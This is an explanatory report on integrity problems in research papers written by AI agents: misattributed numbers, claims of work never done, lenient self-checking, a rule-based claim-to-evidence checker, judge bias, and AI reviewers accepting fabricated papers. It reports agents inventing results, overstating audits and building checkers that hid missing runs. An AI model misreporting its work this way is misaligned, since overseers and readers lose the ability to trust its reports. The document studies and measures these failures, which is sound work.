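The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also powered one of the nine agents. It graded every paper four times, with access to the code and logs. A paper passed a question if at least three of the four gradings were favorable, and it passed the integrity check only if it passed every integrity question.

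| Agent | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Papers that passed at least 90% of integrity questions | Integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 54.4% to 66.5% |

The integrity check is strict because failing any one of about 18 questions fails the paper. A paper with an independent 5% chance of failing each question would fail the check about 60% of the time. This helps explain why 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's papers failed even though it passed nine questions in ten. The six weakest agents failed at least a third of the questions, so the strict rule alone doesn't explain their results.

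Lee and colleagues sorted the reasons for failure into seven overlapping groups. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the logs or other records, and in 68 the agent described work it had never done. Only two papers, one by Kimi K3 and one by GLM-5.3, presented hard-coded results as computed. In the older papers that Chen and colleagues checked, hard-coded or simulated values were the most common cause of false results. The agents in the newer study started with real code and data, which may have made them less likely to make up results.

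Papers that passed the integrity check also took less time to produce, with a median of 2.3 hours compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. The difference disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for which agent wrote each paper, because the slowest agents were among the weaker ones.

Only one of the 135 papers came with all the files and records that the scientists required. None of them, even those that passed the integrity check, met the scientists' standard for success.

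### The checker that reported "41/41"

The agents also checked their own work, often many times. Lee and colleagues reviewed the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had judged its work too leniently.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. The script that launched the experiments included these families only at 7. The agent then wrote another script to check whether all the experiments had finished, but it took the list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the original plan. All 41 runs on that list had finished, so the checker reported "41/41" with nothing missing, even though the list omitted the four planned runs at setting 6. The agent kept relying on the checker in its later reviews.

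Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake. It had to run four test problems on each of two hardware layouts, A and B. It skipped two of the A runs on the grounds that their results would equal ones it already had. Its checking script listed all eight combinations but only tested whether the four B results existed, and the agent then recorded a pass for both layouts.

Some false statements contain no number that a program could look up. In another paper, Claude Fable 5 wrote that certain measurements from different runs agreed "to within a few percent". Lee and colleagues set this sentence beside the values, which are about 53.3 and 2.6. The agent later said that the paper had passed a full audit against 19 integrity rules.

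Other false statements are nearly harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 claimed ten runs with different random seeds for every main method in a comparison, but its logs had only one run for the simplest method, which takes measurements on a fixed grid. That method involves no randomness, so nine more runs would have given the same result, but the instructions required them. Lee and colleagues describe this as a gap in verification, not evidence that the reported runs were fictitious.

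The agents also caught some serious errors. Claude Fable 5 counted how many of 136 simulated plasma conditions would change category under an idealized version of the theory, and got 0. It then noticed that a bug had left the idealized results empty, so there was nothing to compare. After it fixed the bug, the count was 107. In a different paper, it had measured its method as 1.6 times as fast as the standard one, but it had given its own method eight processor threads and the standard method only one. With one thread each, its method was only about 1.08 times as fast. Both original numbers came from real output, so tracing them to a file would not have exposed either error.

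### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues began with the judge's 540 published gradings. Papers failed 469 of 2,376 integrity questions, and the failures were concentrated in a few kinds of question. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the text matched the code and 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced, but only 5% of those about selective reporting and 1% of those about hard-coded values. In a typical failure, the agent claimed to have run ten seeds when it had run nine, or described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never used.

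The team took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each, because a failed question does not show whether a particular number was invented or came from the wrong place. For each number, an annotator saw the sentence or table cell containing it and the three best matches from the agent's result files, and could also search the other files.

Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The annotators found a proper source for 158 of the remaining 211, leaving 53 unsupported. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six had no source in the files.

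The raw share, 47 out of 53, is 89%. But the team deliberately oversampled numbers that its own checking program had approved, so it weighted each labeled number to correct for this. If a paper had 60 numbers that the program had not approved and the team labeled 12 of them, each of the 12 would count five times. With these weights, the share is 81%.

The numbers with the wrong source follow a few recurring patterns:

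| Pattern | What the agent reported | What the value was in its files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of the error in another run |
| Wrong method | A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's score |
| Wrong aggregation | An average over three seeds | The result of a single seed |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | The error of a version with a trained encoder |
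| Unrelated line | An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | The seconds that one step took |
| Setting, not a result | A result of 0.1000 | A training setting |

Some of these errors can do more harm than others. A single seed's result may be close to the average of three, but reporting the baseline's score as the new method's could reverse a paper's conclusion. The study counts values taken from the wrong source but does not measure how far they were from the correct ones.

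The study's weighted accuracy figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the results in these papers had no proper source. The true share may be slightly higher, because when one annotator relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all toward "wrong source". The two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labeled, but both were on the research team.

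The analysis covers only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It leaves out whole numbers because most are counts, indices or years. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents misstate the number of seeds or training epochs, although the judge often found such errors.

### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

An automated search that accepts any number found in the agent's files will also accept misattributed numbers, because they appear there too. In the team's samples, this simple test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also tests whether the number belongs to the right result. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

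The checker first collects the numbers in the paper and their context. For a number in running text, it takes the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column header and caption. It then collects every value in the agent's data files and logs, with its label (such as "test_accuracy") and file name. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because a number the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

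**Value match.** A stored value matches if it rounds to the number in the paper. For a number with d decimal places, this means that the two differ by no more than

½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

For percentages, the checker also tries multiplying the stored value by 100, so the 87.5% accuracy in the first section would match a stored value of 0.875.

**Context score.** The checker then compares the words around the number with the words in each matching entry's label and file name:

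score = (words in common) / √(words in either × words around the number).

Suppose the text around the number has 16 distinct words and the entry has five. If they share four words, they have 17 distinct words between them, and the score is 4/√(17 × 16) ≈ 0.24. If they share only one, they have 20 between them, and the score falls to about 0.06. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12, a threshold the team chose before anyone labeled a number. It also ignores matches in bulk data, such as tables with hundreds of rows, because summary results rarely come from there.

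**Decoys.** A results file may contain hundreds of similar values with similar labels, so even a wrong number could find a good match. To test for this, the checker repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers. For 0.8749, these decoys are 0.8747, 0.8751 and so on, in steps of 0.0002, out to 0.8739 and 0.8759. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys).

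A number passes if p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, p is 1/11 ≈ 0.09 if the real number beats them all and 2/11 ≈ 0.18 if one decoy ties it, so the real number must beat all ten to pass.

The checker gives one of three verdicts:

- Certified: the number has a match with a high enough score, and it beats the decoys.
- Unattributed: the value is in the files, but no entry passes both tests.
- Untraced: the value is not in the files, apart from bulk data.

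In one of two worked examples from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, an agent wrote in a paper that the half-chain entropy, a measure of how strongly two halves of a quantum system are linked, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value. The better match is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and has the value 0.87487, which rounds to 0.8749. Its score is 0.38, and no decoy scores as high, so the checker certifies the number. The human annotators also judged it traceable.

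In the other example, an agent reported 0.1000 for an encoder that works on raw sensor data. This value matches 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. But the highest-scoring match is a training setting with a score of 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker labels the number "unattributed". The annotators agreed that the number had the wrong source. With a threshold of 0.10, only the decoys could have stopped the checker from certifying it.

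### What the checker gets right and what it misses

Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (with a 95% range of 84% to 97%). But it certified only 23% of all the results, so a person or another program would still have to check the rest.

The context score and the decoys protect against different errors. When the team removed the decoy test, precision against the human labels stayed at 92%, and the checker found more of the traceable numbers. The decoys help catch numbers that are made up. When the team deliberately altered values and fed them to the checker, the version without decoys certified 18.9% of them, compared with 1.3% for the full version.

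The team looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. In 13 cases the checker found the right entry but scored it too low, typically because the sentence contained several results and most of its words were about the others. In another 18 cases, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or one with a vague label. Agents could avoid many of these misses by giving their results descriptive names.

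An AI verifier did better at finding traceable numbers. The team gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same three matches and written instructions as the annotators. It recognized about 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. All 19 were values from the wrong source, so it missed 40% of the misattributed numbers. It evidently often accepted a number because the sentence was plausible and the value matched.

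The AI verifier and the checker work best together. Among the numbers the team had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. When the verifier called a number traceable but the checker did not certify it, the verifier was right 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which numbers a person should look at first, but not to settle whether they are traceable.

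Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. They conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers are more traceable, and not just easier for the checker to find, because in the labeled sample it certified about half of the traceable numbers both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents.

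That comparison is weak because the team set certified numbers at about 40% of each paper's sample, which pushes all agents' results toward the same figure. The checker finds only about a third of traceable numbers on average, but to certify 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers with 92% precision, it must have found at least 70% of the traceable ones. So the OpenAI agents' files were probably also easier to search.

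GPT-6 Astra also reported fewer numbers, about 28 per paper in the four papers that the team could check, compared with about 236 per paper for Claude Opus 5. Reporting fewer numbers may have helped it pass the integrity check, but four papers are a small sample.

The Claude Opus 5.5 papers that the team checked had passed 93% of the judge's integrity questions on average, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The rubric has only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, so the judge may have checked only a few main results. The team read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while the agent had calculated others during writing and never saved them.

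### Is it fabrication?

Lee and colleagues write that 114 of the submissions "are not honest". EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, a news report from December 2026, uses the milder term "integrity defects". It also wrongly describes the 64 runs the team inspected as self-assessments by the agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that calling such failures fabrication is premature. They say the typical agent did the work, saved the results, and then attached some of them to the wrong thing.

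A reviewer who checks for invented numbers by looking for values absent from the files will miss most of the errors in these papers. Better record-keeping, such as having agents copy values into the paper automatically instead of retyping them, should help with misattributed numbers.

But the count of 47 out of 53 is weaker evidence for misattribution than it seems. The agents' files contain so many values that most plausible numbers will match one of them by chance. When the team altered real results by seven units in the last digit, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. At that rate, if agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, the expected number of chance matches would be about 47. Leaving out bulk data lowers the match rate to 72% and the expected number to about 38 of the 53.

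The case for misattribution therefore depends on what the matching entries are. A baseline's score reported for the new method and a standard deviation reported as an average both look like mix-ups, but a multiplier that matches only a timing line could easily be invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few matches were with unrelated lines, which supports their view, but they do not give a count for each pattern. Misattribution is probably the more common error in these papers, but the 81% figure does not establish by how much.

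Tracing individual numbers also reveals little about claims of work that was never done, which the judge found in 68 papers. These claims range from one extra seed to whole experiments, and they are a different problem from real numbers reported in the wrong place. "Fabrication" is a fair word for a claimed experiment that never took place, at least if it does not imply intent. Calling the 114 papers as a group "not honest" goes further than the evidence, because a mismatch between a paper and its files rarely shows whether the agent had noticed it.

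### A second judge passed twice as many papers

A single AI judge made by OpenAI gave the integrity verdicts, and OpenAI's two agents had the most passes. Language models sometimes favor text that resembles their own, so the judge might have been biased. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric.

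The Claude judge passed 12 of the 30 papers, while the Astra judge had passed six. It passed seven papers that the Astra judge had failed and failed one that the Astra judge had passed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The Claude judge was also more lenient on the individual integrity questions, where there are more data, failing papers on 5.4 percentage points fewer of them on average.

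| Developer of the agent | Papers | Questions failed, Astra judge | Questions failed, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first by a wide margin. Favoritism probably does not explain their lead, since the Claude judge had no obvious reason to favor them. But the agents ran in different software, which may account for part of the difference between them.

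The failure rate of Anthropic's agents fell by 8.6 points, more than that of either other group, so the Claude judge may have been lenient toward them. But with so few papers, the larger drop could be due to chance. The rate for OpenAI's agents also fell by a larger proportion, more than 60%, compared with about half for Anthropic's.

Before choosing a judge, Lee and colleagues had also had both models grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. The team chose GPT-6 Astra because it was more consistent, but noted that a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

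They also compared the Astra judge with the scientists, who read three anonymous papers for each problem. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a paper had met its goal, and with 83% of their criticisms that the rubric covered. But the scientists did not have to trace numbers through the agents' files, so this agreement is poor evidence that the integrity verdicts are right.

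In at least one case, the Astra judge seems to have been wrong. It marked a paper by Claude Fable 5 as incomplete because some of the data for testing the method on other metals appeared to be missing. Lee and colleagues checked the files and found that this reason was wrong, but they left the verdict in place for now.

Most of the 30 papers failed the integrity check whichever judge was used, with 18 failing even under the more lenient one, but the exact pass rate depends on the judge. The two judges disagreed on 438 questions across the whole rubric, and nobody has checked whether the Claude judge missed real faults or the Astra judge reported faults that were not there.

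## Why exact figures persuade readers

A reader who has only the paper can't trace a number to a log, so they have to judge it partly by how it looks. "Accuracy rose to 87.46%" looks more like a measurement than "accuracy rose to nearly 90%". Psychologists studied this effect long before chatbots, mostly with prices and delivery dates. Researchers studying AI text have mostly looked at other signs of knowledge, such as an answer's length or the number of facts it contains.

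### Digits as a sign of knowledge

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation depends on unstated rules. Speakers should say only what they know to be true and give as much detail as the listener needs but no more. A friend who promises to arrive in "two hours" can turn up half an hour late without having misled anyone. If the friend says "115 minutes", most listeners will assume the estimate is based on something, such as a map with live traffic.

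*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that people can usually round 52 to 50, but that calling 50 "52" can seem misleading.

Listeners also guess why a speaker gave an exact figure. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 45 people about two reports of the same marathon, neither of which mentioned the runner-up. One gave the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes, and the other added 2.92 seconds. 82% thought the second report was more likely to suggest a close finish.

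Some people even prefer an exact wrong answer to a vague correct one. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) describes an older experiment in which the true value was $22.5 billion. Given two estimates, 80% of participants preferred "$18–20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", although only the second contains the true value.

### Experiments with prices, dates and advisers

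In the main 2013 experiment, 112 people estimated how much a shop had paid for a DVD drive that it was selling for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from the shop, estimates averaged $8.20 below the $30 price but only $4.70 below the $29.75 price.

The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Here it was 0.82, which researchers usually call large. But each group had only about 28 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.4.

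The other participants believed that a computer program had calculated the figure by averaging the prices at three shops. For them, the extra digits made almost no difference (d = 0.1). Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people read meaning into digits only when they think a person chose them.

This result also bears on the rival theory that exact numbers make people think in smaller steps. People might adjust down from $29.75 a few cents at a time, but from $30 in whole dollars. Under that theory, the effect should be the same whether a shop or a program supplied the price. The experiment therefore favors the conversational account, but only modestly, because the evidence that the two conditions differ is fairly weak (p just under 0.04).

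In the 2012 paper, ninety students read that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and marked the earliest and latest likely finishing dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

Units also affected choices. Another 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike. When the descriptions gave battery life in hours, 26% chose the cheaper device, which lasted "up to 2 hours". When they gave it in minutes, 57% chose the same device, described as lasting "up to 120 minutes".

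The effect seems to depend on whether the source could know the answer. In a third experiment, 128 people read that a new car would go on sale in either "2 years" or "104 weeks", and estimated how late it would be if it were delayed. When the news came from the company's head of research, they expected a delay of 17.6 months after "2 years" but only 9.6 months after "104 weeks". When it came from a rumor on a fan website, the gap was smaller (17.4 and 13.8 months) and could easily be due to chance.

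Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested more directly whether exact figures make a source look confident. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, participants in the first of their two experiments saw other people's supposed answers to geography questions. Some answers were rounded, such as 21 miles, and some were more exact, such as 20.85 miles. Participants judged the people who gave more exact answers to be more confident.

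The second experiment was a game in which players guessed the prices of goods with suggestions from an audience. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives the sample as 163 paid participants. After seeing suggestions such as "$60" or "$63", players chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, and they tended to pick those who had given more exact figures. This is closer to the position of someone reading a paper, who also has to choose a source without knowing the right answer.

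Exact figures may be persuasive without being useful. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* reports a randomized experiment in which people read news stories with either round or exact numbers. Those given round numbers were better at recalling the approximate values and making estimates from them.

### When extra digits put experts off

By March 2016, researchers had published 49 studies of how exactness affects anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 49 found that more exact numbers had a stronger pull. That record is suspiciously good, because even if the effect is real and each study had a 90% chance of detecting it, the chance of all 49 detecting it would be less than 1%. Some studies that didn't detect the effect probably went unpublished, and the true effect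 may be smaller than the published one.

Loschelder and colleagues suspected that the pattern held only for amateurs, who had supplied nearly all the data. They ran five experiments with 1,320 people, many of them professionals. In the first, estate agents and members of the public saw a house listed at about €980,000, with the price given to between two significant digits (€980,000) and eight (for example, €978,781.63).

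Each extra digit raised the highest price amateurs would pay by about €30,000 on average. Among estate agents, the price rose at first and then fell. The fitted curve peaks at about €724,000 for five digits and drops to about €616,000 for eight. Experienced agents apparently know that houses aren't valued to the cent, and they rated sellers who set such exact prices as less competent.

The evidence for the experts' curve is stronger across all the experiments than in any single one. In the first two, the tests for a sharper bend than in the amateurs' curve narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.067 and 0.083). But the drop appeared again among estate agents valuing a chemical plant and among car salespeople. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (2019) repeated the test with 400 estate agents, using a plan registered in advance. Very exact prices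 put them off for both a house and a motor yacht, which is outside their field.

Experts offer less when a price is too exact, but an explanation can reverse most of that drop. In the fourth experiment, car salespeople would pay an average of €23,931 for a used car when the seller asked for a moderately exact price, such as €27,830, and €20,929 when the price included cents. Another group also saw a price with cents, but the seller explained that it was an expert's valuation, corrected for things like a small scratch. This group would pay €23,350.

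Expertise may therefore protect readers of scientific papers less than it protects buyers of houses. Papers nearly always explain where their numbers came from, and an AI system can write a convincing methods section for an experiment that never took place. Two decimal places are also normal in many fields. A machine learning researcher who sees 87.46% in a table has little reason to find it odd, unless the paper reports a test set of only 200 examples.

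### What exactness is worth as evidence

Trusting exact figures is often sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analyzed estimates that people gave when they were unsure of the answer. The more exact estimates tended to be more accurate, and exactness gave information about accuracy that people's stated confidence did not.

Bayes' rule shows how much information the digits carry. Suppose that a human colleague gives exact figures for 80% of the things they have measured and for 20% of the things they have not, and uses round or vague figures for the rest. The odds that a figure comes from a real measurement are then

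odds after seeing an exact figure = odds before × (80% / 20%) = odds before × 4.

Suppose a colleague has measured 50 of 100 quantities, and gives exact figures for 40 of the 50 they measured and 10 of the 50 they did not. Then 40 of the 50 exact figures, or 80%, come from measurements. Seeing an exact figure therefore raises the odds that the colleague measured the quantity from 1:1 to 4:1.

Now suppose a language model writes up the same 100 quantities and gives an exact figure for every one. The multiplier is 100% / 100% = 1, so the chance that an exact figure was measured stays at 50%. A reader who treats the model like the colleague will be 80% sure that each figure was measured.

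Models don't always invent exact figures for things they haven't measured, but training has often rewarded them for guessing. When a source guesses often, its exact figures quickly become weaker evidence that it measured anything. If a model gives exact figures for everything it measured and for 90% of what it did not, an exact figure multiplies the odds that the result was measured by only about 1.1. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI-written papers, so the example shows how the reasoning works, not how far to trust any particular model.

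Even a large multiplier would support only the claim that someone measured or computed something. It would not show that the number is attributed to the right method. The 0.9992, for example, belonged to the baseline but was attributed to a different method.

The same reasoning explains the DVD experiment. A program that averages prices will print cents whether or not the average is useful, so people were right to ignore the extra digits.

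### Facts, length and citations in AI answers

As of December 2026, no one appears to have tested whether the number of digits in an AI system's answers affects how much people believe them. The closest study is *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which tested indicators of how factual a chatbot's answer is. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether it had been correct. Researchers could use the same design to compare "about 87%" with "87.46%".

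The older experiments don't settle what such a test would find. The program in the DVD study displayed a message that it was fetching prices and calculating, so participants knew that no person had chosen the digits. A chatbot writes in ordinary sentences, and an AI-written paper can look just like a human one. It is only a guess, but readers may therefore trust an AI's figures as they would a person's.

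The evidence about the number of facts is much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

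Providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while a plain instruction to be persuasive shifted them by 8.3. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. A language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample.

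After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims made models more persuasive. Instructing one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model pushed to produce more facts probably runs out of accurate ones and makes up the rest.

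*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including champion debaters. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than every group. When the team limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

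Participants said whether they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of claims that were false. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

These results apply only loosely to numbers in papers, since a checkable claim, such as "Hospital waiting lists grew last year", may contain no numbers. Limiting the model also changed the length and speed of its messages, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference. The participants were chatting about politics and had less reason to be careful than a scientist who plans to build on a result. Still, if people can't tell which of 37 claims are false, a longer results section probably won't make them more suspicious.

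Longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 301 people saw answers from three older models and judged how likely each answer was to be right. In one part, some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

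Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Guessing would score 50%. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored about 75% to 78% on the same measure.

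In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much less confident in an answer when it began with "I am not sure", although the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's confidence became a better guide to which answers were right. A rounded figure or an error bar might help readers in a similar way, if the model has a sound basis for the uncertainty it reports.

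Citations can also make an answer more convincing. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when it gave citations, but that those who checked the citations tended to trust the answers less. The study's explanation is that skeptical people are more likely to check, though perhaps the sources disappointed them.

The appearance of rigor can sway language models too. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that adding impossible statistics to a source increased its influence on six models about 74% as much as adding valid ones did, which is a concern for using AI to review research.

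## Whether reviewers stop false numbers

Peer review is the main check on a paper before publication, and some reviewers are now language models. An AI reviewer comments on a paper and scores it. Some AI scientist systems have a built-in reviewer and keep a revision only if the score does not drop. If the reviewer gives a good score to a draft with false numbers, this process does little to correct them.

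### Papers with no experiments behind them

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes machine learning papers without doing any research. They kept the basic writing instructions of the first AI Scientist and removed every step that ran an experiment. Given a topic, the system made up results, graphed them and wrote a paper in the usual format. It also used presentation tricks, such as claiming extraordinary gains or polishing the layout. The team tested five such tricks separately and then together.

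Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and the team averaged their scores. The reviewers received only the paper and gave no feedback to the writing system.

To choose a pass mark, the team had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. A mark of 7 out of 10 gave an acceptance rate closest to ICLR's, which was about 32%. The team also used a looser mark of 6.67. Real papers with that score or higher had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by the human reviewers.

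The AI reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers at the stricter threshold, depending on the trick, and between 49% and 82% at the looser one. Claiming extraordinary gains worked best. Even with the least successful trick, fabricated papers passed the stricter threshold about as often as real submissions.

The paper later appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. In the proceedings abstract, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an acceptance rate of "up to 18%", while the preprint and the project page for *BadScientist* both give 82.0%. The lower figure does not fit the preprint's results, in which no trick had an acceptance rate below 32%. Since 18 and 82 add up to 100, the abstract may give the share of rejected papers by mistake, but it does not explain the number.

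At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about between 31% and 52% of the papers, according to GPT-5, which classified the comments. The reviewer that raised concerns most often, o3, still gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. For o4-mini the share was between 50% and 100%, but it raised concerns so rarely that these percentages are based on a handful of papers.

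A second test weakens these results as evidence that the reviewers recognized fakes and let them through. The team mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ICLR submissions, and the reviewers raised concerns about 57% of the 100 papers, a higher rate than for any of the six groups of fabricated papers. Unless these 50 fakes were unusually suspicious, the reviewers must have doubted the real papers at least as often as the fakes. A concern was therefore poor evidence of fabrication, and a reviewer had some reason not to let it decide the score.

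The team then told the reviewers to look for fabricated content. They raised concerns about 86% of the papers, up from 57%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. Both acceptance rates combine real and fabricated papers, so it is unclear which kind accounts for the increase.

With the new instruction, o3 identified 82% of the fabricated papers but wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. When it gave a verdict without writing a review, it identified 98% of the fabricated papers but wrongly flagged 84% of the real ones. The other two models did little or no better than guessing.

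All three AI reviewers are now well out of date. The study also had no human reviewers, so it does not show whether people would have done better on the same papers. A person who had only the text would have faced the same basic problem, because a well-made table does not prove that an experiment took place.

### The same papers with and without their files

Giving reviewers the code and logs should help them catch false numbers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 39 computer science papers each, in a setup called ResearchArena. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent chose its own ideas within 13 broad topics and ran the experiments.

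A tool called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored every paper from 0 to 10 on the text alone. Then all three agents reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to the code, results and logs. Finally, two members of the team inspected each paper and its files together.

| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with the files | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with false references |
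|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When reviewers had only the text, Claude Code's papers scored between real papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and ones it had accepted (5.59). When reviewers also had the files, average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex.

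The files may not explain the whole drop, because the reviewers changed too. The agents' instructions differed from the Stanford tool's and told them to rate the integrity of the results. Isolating the effect of the files would have required the same reviewers to assess each paper with and without the files.

Two human inspectors found that the text did not match the files in 30 of Kimi Code's 39 papers, compared with 12 of Claude Code's and two of Codex's. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when an experiment failed. The counts also include papers that describe settings or components missing from the code, so a mismatch does not always mean a false number. The inspectors judged each paper together, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

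Even with the files, the reviewers scored Claude Code's papers slightly higher overall than Codex's, although mismatches were six times as common in Claude Code's. They did rate Codex best on the integrity of its results, but they rated Claude Code best on novelty and significance. Codex's experiments were also often too small, and 41% of its papers had thin evidence, compared with 26% of Claude Code's. But in an overall score, an interesting idea can make up for unreliable results, and a reader who sees only that score can't tell when this has happened.

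Eight of the 13 topics, such as computer vision, needed a graphics processor, which makes experiments harder to run correctly. The text-only tool gave Codex and Kimi Code higher scores on these topics than on the other five, but reviewers who had the files gave all three agents lower scores on them. Zhang and colleagues think the text-only tool gave higher scores for good presentation, since agents can write polished papers in well-known fields even when the experiments are incomplete.

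The text-only tool also barely separated good human-written papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers were 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers' average scores for the same papers were 1.52 points apart. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, because the human scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted.

### Planted errors in real papers

A reviewer doesn't need any files to notice that two numbers in a paper disagree. Nguyen and Bagci tested whether AI reviewers notice this and whether it affects their scores. They took 60 papers on machine learning, computer vision and language technology that researchers had posted since 1 September 2026, too recently for the reviewing models to have seen them in training. They then prepared five versions of each:

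- the original paper
- one wrong number
- five wrong numbers
- the same five numbers deleted from their sentences
- no experiments section and no tables

Each wrong number contradicted the rest of the paper. Most were off by 2 to 4 points. For example, a sentence gives an accuracy of 84.8% when a table implies 81.8%.

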